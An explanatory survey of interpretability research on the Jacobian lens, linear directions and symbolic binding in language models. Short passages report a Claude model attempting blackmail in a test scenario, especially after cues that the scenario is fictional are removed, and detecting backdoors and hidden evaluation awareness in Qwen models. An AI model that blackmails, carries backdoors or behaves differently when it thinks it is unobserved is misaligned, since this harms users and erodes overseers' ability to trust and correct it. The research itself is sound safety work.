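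The logit lens assumes a version of the constancy claim, that a word's unembedding vector means the same thing at an inner layer as at the output. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain why this may be false. Only the end of the network has to line up with the output matrix. Before that, a layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation, and later layers can rotate, amplify or mix it. They cite Belrose and others, who found that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

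Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final prediction. As a result, it can miss the intermediate steps on the way to an answer. For a question that leads from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

### Working back from the output

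*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., Anthropic, 2026) replaced the trained correction with a measurement of cause and effect. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Adding a small vector δ to an activation at an inner layer changes the final activation, at the same position or a later one, by approximately Kδ. K is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the final activation changes with each coordinate of the inner one. K differs from prompt to prompt because the layers in between are non-linear. The researchers averaged K over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text to get one matrix J for each layer.

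If u is a token's unembedding vector, and we ignore the final normalisation, adding δ changes the token's score on average by

u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

The vector v = Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. Of all small steps of a given length, a step along v raises the token's average score the most.

As a toy example, let the unembedding vector of "spider" be (1, 0), and suppose the remaining layers turn an activation (x, y) into (2y, x). The score for "spider" is then 2y, so its J-lens vector is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to its unembedding vector. For the activation (0, 1), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, while the J-lens gives it a score of 2. The two lenses agree only when J is the identity matrix.

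Averaging over many contexts separates a model's general disposition to say a word from its use of the concept in one prompt. When a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, pushing the model towards "spider" also makes "8" more likely. It doesn't do so in most other text, so the average mainly keeps the push's effect on "spider". The J-lens gives "trumpet" one direction per layer, whereas the linear maps for single relations, such as musicians and their instruments, gave it a different inner direction for each relation.

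A Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, but the lens applies J to the whole activation h, with scores W norm(Jh). *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bias this introduces when the remaining layers are non-linear. It also finds that the effects J measures are concentrated on the near future, so the words the model "might say later" are mostly words it might say fairly soon.

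On the Gemma prompt about webs, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, and the J-lens recovered the step more often than the other lenses in all six. Averaging over just ten passages was enough for the J-lens to outperform the others.

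### Why the J-space is not a subspace

A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its J-lens vectors generally span the whole activation space. We could then write any activation as a combination of them in many different ways, so finding one such combination would not be informative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients.

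The J-space is not a subspace, because it does not always contain the sum of two of its points or the negative of a point. For example, if three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is allowed at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. Adding (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), which lie on two of the rays, gives (0.5, 0.87), which lies on none of them. With 25 vectors allowed, each choice of 25 gives a cone instead of a ray, and the J-space is the union of all the cones.

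The researchers got the figure of 25 by rebuilding activations from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction would. The median stopping point was about 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the network. The figure doesn't count separate ideas, because vectors for many related words can be active together. After the model had read a few animals in a list of 80, the J-lens vectors for nearly all 80 were active, including those for animals it hadn't read yet. When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read were active at any one time.

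Other writers use the name "J-space" more loosely, so claims about it may concern different objects in different papers. Barez and colleagues use it for the range of layers where the lens works best, and some papers call the J-space a subspace.

### Swapping one word for another

The J-lens may list "spider" even if the model doesn't use that direction to answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. They left the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

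This swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one hidden step, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers compared swapping the hidden step, "spider", with swapping the answer, "8", at different depths. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers use "spider" to work out the number. This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector.

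A harder test is whether the same direction works across different questions. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Swaps worked less reliably in the full experiment, which covered four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words) with four questions for each. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Failures were most common when the original concept's vector was only weakly present before the swap, so the model may have stored those concepts in some other way.

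#### Spanish without "Spanish"

In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that didn't name its language. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

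"Spanish" appeared just as often in the J-lens lists when the swap had no effect. A word's presence in the list therefore doesn't prove that the model is using that direction for its current task. The model must also represent the language somewhere else, in a form that the swap doesn't change.

An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks at a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lists. It output "46", and the same swap changed the output to "65". The curved representation of line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of something the J-lens doesn't capture.

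### A small part with a large effect

In the layers where the lens works, the J-space part of an activation explains at most 10% of its variance beyond what random directions would. To find out what this part does, the researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

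They did this for two tasks. In one, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it, and the J-space part accounted for 6–7% of the variance of these concept vectors. In the other, the model answered questions with a hidden step, and the J-space part accounted for about 10–15%.

| Part swapped | Naming the item: new item in top five | Hidden step: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
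| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. They also rescaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same length, so the experiment doesn't compare their effects at their natural sizes. If the J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, its natural length is only about a quarter of the remainder's.

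Holding the coordinates fixed is also a weak test in the naming task. Near the output, a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its unembedding vector, so fixing its coordinate there largely fixes the word's score, and the remainder could have little effect. The hidden-step task is more convincing because the researchers held "China" fixed while the answer was another word, such as "Beijing".

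They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero, but scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

### Consequences for the two accounts

The constancy claim does not hold for unembedding vectors. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors were nearly at right angles to the unembedding vectors of the same tokens. The average cosine similarity between the two rose from near zero to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the way through the network, and approached 1 only in the last few layers. Removing a J-lens vector changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing the logit-lens vector for the same word.

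A weaker version of the vocabulary-direction account fits the evidence better. In the middle layers, one matrix per layer turns a word's unembedding vector into a direction that often works across quite different questions. We still start from the unembedding vector, but we also need to know how the later layers transform it. Even at double strength, nearly half the swaps across different questions failed.

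The swaps are good evidence for the weak form of the LRH. The model's answers change roughly as they would if the hidden concept had been different, which is a stricter test than whether a probe can detect the concept. But the J-lens can't show that the strong form is true. Its formula gives every token a vector in any network, even an untrained one, so a token's vector isn't evidence that the model has a corresponding feature.

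Most of what the model represents also seems to have no word attached. Only a small fraction of SAE latents had writing directions close to the J-space, and the others were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. These others could still be linear features, which the LRH allows, but they don't fit the claim that everything in the model is tied to a vocabulary direction.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the word "blackmail" appeared in the list only as "black". "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". A concept with no short name might be spread over several loosely related tokens, or not appear at all.

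Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made a "template lens" to deal with longer names. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, then averaged the model's activations at the stopping points. If μ_w is this average for word w, μ the average over all the words and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the word's vector is approximately

Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

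Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as names got longer. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

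Ambiguous words have the opposite problem. *J-Space* points out that several meanings can share a token, while translations and spelling variants of one concept have separate tokens. The J-lens vector for "May" measures the model's tendency to write that token, whether it names a month or begins a polite request, so a swap could affect both meanings.

In the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or it may have them in a form that the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at about this depth. The researchers replaced a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country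 and then switched abruptly to the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so noise in the lens can't explain the change.

Averaging also favours certain kinds of feature. Suppose a feature reverses the answer to a question, raising "yes" in half of all contexts and lowering it equally in the other half. Its average effect on "yes" is zero, so the J-lens would miss it however important it was. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the lens favours "coherent" features, whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The J-space may therefore look like a shared store of concepts partly because the method picks out directions with widely shared effects. This doesn't account for the successful swaps, but it makes it harder to infer how the rest of the model works.

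### Tests on open models

Anthropic's experiments used its own Claude models, but the method also works on open ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied it to versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared each altered model's weights with the original's, found the directions that had changed most, and used a lens to turn these into lists of tokens. A good list would contain a word naming the hidden behaviour.

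At a typical layer, the J-lens ranked such a word higher than the logit lens in 10 of 12 tests. But it rarely did better when the researchers combined the layers, because the same unrelated tokens appeared at many of them. A refinement called the J++-lens averages Jacobians separately for eight clusters of activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known hidden steps. It improved on the logit lens in all 12 tests and put a correct word in the top ten in 11 of them. So part of the J-lens's noise seems to come from averaging over positions where the model is doing very different things.

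Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether J-lens readings can predict something already known about a model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognised that it was taking a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using 22 scores based on J-lens words related to evaluation and deployment. The scores didn't consistently do better than guessing.

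This seems to conflict with a result from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. In the blackmail scenario, removing the J-lens vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of replies in which Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. But a direction can have a strong effect in one scenario even if its reading doesn't separate cases across many kinds of prompt. The Qwen model also mostly used the symbol for questions that looked like exam questions, which it might recognise without activating a word like "evaluation". Linear probes and a language model trained to answer questions about activations were also unreliable on the same task.

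Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, looked for who did what to whom, which a list of words leaves out. In two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3.6-27B, linear probes on the full residual stream identified these roles almost perfectly. Probes on the J-space part did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. In two of the models, pushing activations along a role direction changed which person the model named, but it changed the model's assignment of roles no more than control pushes did. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors specifically damaged role assignment in only one model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The J-space may show who the participants in a sentence are without reliably showing the relation between them.

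### Do different models have the same word directions?

If J-lens vectors reflect what words mean, their arrangement should be similar in different models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this on 45 language, vision and multimodal models. For the language models, they computed the cosine between the J-lens vectors for each pair of words in a set of 1,456, then compared these cosines across model families. Their measure is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when the two sets of cosines are proportional.

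Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64. When the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained output matrices, agreement was 0.57, so much of the agreement comes from the vocabulary vectors and the rest from training the layers. Removing what word counts and GloVe vectors could predict reduced late-layer agreement only to 0.72.

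These cosines don't depend on an arbitrary choice of geometry. Murphy and Brostow show that, because RMSNorm depends on ordinary length, the only changes of coordinates the next layer can undo are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, which all preserve cosines. But a J-lens vector is still a kind of probe, so it may not be the best vector to add when steering the model.

Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions from one model to another. They fitted a rotation to 6,000 words, applied it to the J-lens vectors of 300 others, and used the rotated vectors to steer the second model. They then compared each transferred vector's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the second model's own vector. In the middle layers, the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation, which is 92% of the 0.85 reached by the best linear map.

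#### Words and pictures

The method also works between text and images. Murphy and Brostow rotated the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model into Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images. When they added it to one half of a picture containing two dogs, the model reported an elephant in that half only. Across many pairs of objects, the change appeared in the intended half in 92% of tests.

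Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so the researchers also tested 19 image classifiers that were trained without text, only to sort images into 1,000 numbered classes. A word's vector from a language model raised the matching class's score, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector did. Going from classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the rise in the classifiers was shared with related classes, such as similar animals. The matching class rose more than every related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

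So there is some agreement without shared text, but much of it concerns broad categories. Vision models trained without class labels showed no clear agreement of this kind, although their activations resembled those of language models. The labels a model learns to produce may therefore matter as much as what it learns about. If so, J-lens vectors are better evidence about how models organise their possible outputs than about how they represent the world in general.

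### Must linear readout produce fixed directions?

The evidence so far shows that some words have usable directions in some layers. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's architecture makes something like these directions unavoidable. Attention heads move information between positions by multiplying activations by fixed matrices, and the output matrix is also fixed. The paper concludes that any feature a model passes through these matrices must occupy a subspace that stays the same in every context.

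Its main theorem is about a feature f for which some vector w satisfies

w · h(c) = g(f(c))

in every context c, where h(c) is the activation and g turns the feature's value into a number. The proof divides each activation into a relevant part and a remainder at right angles to w. The relevant parts from all the contexts span a subspace, which is the fixed subspace of the theorem.

The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain. If a feature can be read correctly in every context with a single vector w, a linear probe for it already exists. In Lee and colleagues' terms for the LRH, the information is present in linear form. The theorem doesn't establish which features meet this condition, or why any should.

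An activation can be divided in more than one way, contrary to another claim in the proof. If w is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), the relevant part and the remainder could be (3, 0) and (0, 4), (3, 1) and (0, 3), or (3, 4) and (0, 0). Both conditions hold in each case. If we require the relevant part to lie along w, the subspace is always just the line through w, whatever the model has learned, but without that requirement it could be the whole space.

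The subspace also doesn't have to contain all the information about the feature. For example, in the activation (f, f), we can read f from either coordinate. Something similar happened in GPT-J, which usually still output the right letter after researchers removed its first-letter directions.

#### What a linear map requires

A fixed matrix can carry information that isn't encoded linearly. If the days of the week form a circle, a matrix turns the circle into an ellipse or another circle, and a later non-linear layer can still recover the day. The argument for linear directions is strongest at the output, where the model must turn its final activation directly into scores.

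Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division, replacing the usual output matrix with a non-linear network. In one run, the model got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In runs where the embeddings formed a circle, the probe also succeeded. This suggests that a model with a non-linear readout doesn't need linear structure. But the feed-forward layers in the middle of an ordinary transformer also read their inputs non-linearly, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that every feature there will be linear. The researchers acknowledge that features that control which tokens the model attends to may also be exceptions.

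#### Directions from the tokens themselves

According to the paper's other theorem, a token supplies the direction for its own feature. If we pass "France" through the model, the resulting activation should be proportional to the direction for France in any context. This can't be exactly right, because in the same paper an activation is a feature's direction plus everything else the model represents, and the activation for "France" also includes spelling, grammar and position.

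A looser version of this idea has some support. The researchers compared each Llama-3-8B attention head's output for a word like "France" with its output for phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of classes, 86% to 98% of heads gave more similar outputs when the word and phrases matched than when they didn't.

They also used the words' vectors as a classifier, after subtracting the average over all the classes. The best head in Llama-3-8B assigned 83% of the phrases to the correct country out of five, and 84% to the correct kind of animal out of six. It did worse on emotions, at 52% for six classes. The best of GPT-2-small's 144 heads reached 25% on animals. This is barely better than chance, since random guessing gives 17% on average and the highest score among 144 random classifiers would be expected to be about 22%.

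These directions come from activations inside attention heads, so they aren't token embeddings or unembedding vectors. They show that a word and a description of the same thing can produce similar activations, but they don't show that a vocabulary vector keeps its meaning throughout the model.

The paper's test of ambiguity is also hard to interpret. Saurez and colleagues combined phrases about fruits and companies, then classified them using either a single "Apple" vector or separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". Accuracy was 69% with the single vector and 65.7% with the separate ones. They conclude that "Apple" contains both meanings at once. But the single vector leaves one fewer class to choose from and counts as correct for either meaning, so accuracy could be higher without the vector separating the fruit from the company.

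## Do directions behave like symbols?

In everyday speech, something is symbolic if people associate it with a meaning. The kind–cruel axis is symbolic in this sense, and a direction built from a tarot card may be too. Computer scientists and philosophers often define a symbol more strictly, as a unit in a system such as arithmetic or a programming language.

A symbol in this classical sense must meet three requirements. It keeps its identity across contexts, so the "7" in "4 − 7" is the same symbol as the "7" in "7 − 4". It is discrete, meaning it is either present or absent. It also combines with other symbols in a way that makes their arrangement matter, which is why the two subtractions have different answers.

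### Parts with meanings of their own

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time did not meet the combination requirement. In a classical system, a complex expression has meaningful parts, and the system's operations depend on how those parts fit together. A machine with the rule "from P&Q, write P" can get from A&B to A, and it can apply the same rule to expressions it has never processed before.

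A simple network might instead have a node labelled "A&B" that activates another node labelled "A". But the first node doesn't contain a part that means A, and the network needs a separate connection for every such inference. The labels are also only for the reader, since the network would run the same way if we renamed the nodes. Similarly, renaming an SAE latent that researchers have called "Golden Gate Bridge" wouldn't change how the model runs.

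Spreading a representation over many neurons gives it parts, but those parts needn't have meanings of their own, which leaves the problem unsolved. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a classical system. So for a transformer, we need to know whether its vectors have meaningful parts and whether its behaviour depends on how those parts are arranged.

### The binding problem

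Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), and a model represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its nouns. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then both become (1, 1), so the sum lacks binding, meaning it doesn't record who bit whom.

Adding directions for "agent" (the one who bites) and "patient" (the one bitten) doesn't help. If each of the four items has its own dimension, both sentences become (1, 1, 1, 1), because a sum doesn't record which items belong together.

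We could instead reserve the first two numbers for the agent and the last two for the patient:

| Sentence | Agent | Patient | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

This is compatible with the LRH if we count "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" as separate features. But in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models store an independent direction for every pair of word and role, because there would be so many of them. Independent directions would also make it hard to generalise. A model that had learned only "dog as patient" could not work out the direction for "dog as agent".

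### Building symbols out of vectors

A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, builds the vector for each pair from a vector for the item, called the filler, and a vector for its role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The slots in the dog example are a special case, with agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). Now suppose that the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6). "Dog bites man" becomes

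| | | |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| man | 0.8 | −0.6 |

None of the four numbers belongs to a single role any more, but we can still recover the agent. Taking the inner product of each row with the agent role vector, (0.6, 0.8), gives 1 for "dog" and 0 for "man". Using the patient role vector gives 0 and 1. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. If they aren't at right angles, we have to take the inner products with adjusted vectors instead of the role vectors themselves.

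The tables can become large, since 1,000-dimensional fillers and 10-dimensional roles need 10,000 numbers. Vector symbolic architectures are a related family of methods, and many keep the vectors the same size. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a matrix M marks the role, so a sentence could be M × agent + patient.

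Two dimensions are too few for this to work well. If M rotates vectors by 90 degrees anticlockwise, "dog bites man" becomes (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2), while "man bites dog" becomes (−1, 0) + (1, 0) = (0, 0) because the two vectors cancel. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation would make M × dog nearly orthogonal to every word's vector, so the vectors would interfere much less.

Knittel and colleagues looked for such operations in the weights of GPT-2 small. They tried to match each neuron's input weights with a plain sum of other vectors in the model, which for first-layer neurons were mostly token embeddings. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, the best sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights.

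That figure is less impressive than it looks, because there are about 50,000 tokens to choose from. By a rough calculation, adding the 40 best matches among 50,000 random vectors would give a cosine of about 0.6 with a random target in 768 dimensions. The contents of the sums are better evidence. For example, one neuron's sum consisted mostly of first names. This shows that a neuron can respond to a set of words, but that doesn't require binding.

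### How language models bind

Transformers have an advantage over the toy model with a single sum because they keep a separate vector at each token position. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how the older LLaMA and Pythia models use these vectors. They told the models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in.

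Their hypothesis was that the model adds a binding vector to each activation to mark which pair it belongs to:

activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + first binding vector for people

activation at "France" = vector for France + first binding vector for countries

"Bob" and "Thailand" get the second binding vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching mark.

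To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors by averaging across 500 samples, then used that difference to swap the two countries' binding vectors. If the hypothesis is right, LLaMA-30B should now output that Alice lives in Bangkok.

| Marks exchanged | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
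| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's city. Swapping both sets of marks restored the original pairs, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The binding vectors also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three people, the researchers removed the vectors, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then put in vectors from another task. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's vectors. With vectors from a task with longer biographical descriptions, accuracy was only 47%.

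The sum works here because "Alice" and "Bob" have separate activations. If we added all four activations together, the total would be the same no matter which country was paired with which person. Binding vectors therefore depend on token positions to keep the pairs apart and on attention to compare the marks.

#### Longer lists

With only two or three pairs, a model can answer by keeping track of their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups. Their method is easiest to follow with four pairs:

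| | Pairs in the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Donor | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

Just before the model retrieves the answer, the researchers replace the final activation in the original prompt with the one from the donor prompt. If that activation means "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it is a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

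The model used all three methods of lookup. In Gemma-2-2B, order determined the answer near the start and end of a 20-group list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the one that order indicated, which suggests that the model encoded position only roughly. The other two methods were much more precise. This mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

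They also checked that the pointer wasn't the answer itself. When they replaced it with a pointer to a word missing from the original prompt, such as "cod", the model didn't output "cod". The same replacement one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did make it output "cod".

A formula combining the three methods predicted Gemma's answers with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using exact order alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. These scores are for one task about music, but they show how misleading the two-pair case can be.

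#### A whole sentence in one vector

Separate positions can't solve the binding problem if the model has to store a whole sentence in one vector. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks use tensor products in this case. They trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, and fitted a tensor product formula to the vectors encoding the lists. They then fed the formula's vectors to the part of the network that produces the output.

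When the formula identified each letter's place by counting from both ends of the list, the output was entirely correct at least 97% of the time on average for every task and type of network. A formula that gave all the letters the same role lost their order, so it worked well only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order. A formula that used each letter's neighbours as its role did worse than counting from both ends, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. The good fit therefore isn't just a result of having many adjustable numbers.

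McCoy and colleagues report similar structure in seven large language models, in the activations at the full stop after a list or sentence. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject even when they had fitted it only to sentences where the word had other roles. This result is hard to explain if the model has a separate, unrelated direction for each pair of word and role.

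Researchers have to propose the roles in advance, and a formula with more detailed roles can fit a network that uses simpler ones. So a good fit shows that some tensor product describes the vectors well, but not which roles the model uses or how its layers compute them.

### Variables without words

Symbols can be variables, like the *x* in an equation, as well as particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

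Three groups of attention heads seem to complete patterns of two roles, A and B, in steps. Heads in early layers compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one as A or B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Later heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished example.

The researchers separated roles from tokens by writing pairs of prompts in which the same token was A in one and B in the other. Copying the outputs of the early and middle heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model's prediction towards the answer for the other pattern. Disabling the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while control heads from the same layers had a similar effect only after the researchers disabled almost all of them.

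However, the variables weren't fully abstract. The outputs of the early and middle heads mainly reflected the roles but also carried some information about which tokens filled them.

#### When do variables develop?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models on the same kind of problem. They averaged the activations at the third token of an example over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then used the difference between the two averages to change one role into the other. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the model then gave the other pattern's answer.

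The flip rate rose from about 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it rose from 5% for models trained on two patterns to 95% for models trained on ten.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how many tokens appeared in only one role during training. When every token could be A or B, the flip rate was 98%. When each token always had the same role, the flip rate was close to zero. The models still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, which they could do by memorising each token's role. Good performance on familiar kinds of problem is therefore poor evidence that a model uses variables.

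The high flip rates are good evidence that some directions represent a role regardless of which token fills it. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model lacks variables, since the model might represent them non-linearly or at another position.

A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. It received the embeddings of all the tokens joined into one long vector, so each position already had its own slot, like the agent and patient slots in the dog example. This suggests that attention isn't necessary when inputs are short and have a fixed layout. The small transformers only partly reproduced what happens in Llama. They developed heads that assign roles, but applied the pattern by rotating activations instead of using the two later groups of heads.

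### Do directions form a lattice of concepts?

Symbols can be bound together in a sentence, but they can also form categories, as in "a robin is a bird". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) tries to derive this structure from linear directions by giving each attribute a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its value along that direction reaches the threshold.

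Suppose the first coordinate measures feathers, the second measures flight, and both thresholds are 0.5:

| Animal | Vector | Feathers? | Flies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (0.9, 0.8) | yes | yes |
| Penguin | (0.9, 0.1) | yes | no |
| Bat | (0.1, 0.9) | no | yes |

A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. "Feathered" covers the sparrow and the penguin, and "flying" covers the sparrow and the bat. The meet, or intersection, of these two concepts contains only the sparrow. Their join, the smallest concept that includes both, covers all three animals. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a meet and a join.

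Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce such a lattice. But the proof works for any table of yes-or-no answers, including one filled in by tossing coins, so it gives no evidence that the model has learned a lattice.

Xiong had GPT-4o list the attributes of thousands of concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their categories. Many of these attributes are linearly readable. In three models, directions fitted to GPT-4o's labels recovered the attributes with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions.

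Recovering the categories was harder. Scores for predicting whether one concept belongs to another ranged from 57% to 77%. For plants in Mistral-7B, the method scored 57.1%, while a simpler baseline scored 60.5%.

Some of the intersections don't make sense. The top results for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" included "puppy" and "terrier", but a terrier isn't a wolf. This may be partly due to the scoring formula. By Xiong's definition, a meet must have every attribute of both concepts, but the formula takes the lower of their two scores for each attribute, which seems to keep only what they share.

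Xiong also sets the thresholds, placing each one halfway between the average readings for objects with and without the attribute, but doesn't test whether the model uses that point as a boundary. A lattice of attributes can represent "feathered and flying" but not who bit whom, because intersecting attributes gives the same result in either order.

### Graded variables

The case for calling some directions symbol-like rests mainly on interventions. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a system to contain structured symbols and that structure to cause its behaviour. Experiments that exchange binding vectors and roles test this causal requirement quite directly. The J-lens swaps also show that a model can use one direction to answer several different questions.

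*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) argues instead that symbols are primarily tools for communication, which an agent can also use to describe its own thinking to itself. On this view, the thinking consists of patterns of neural activity that aren't symbols, so the label "agent" might describe a direction well without being a unit that the model computes with.

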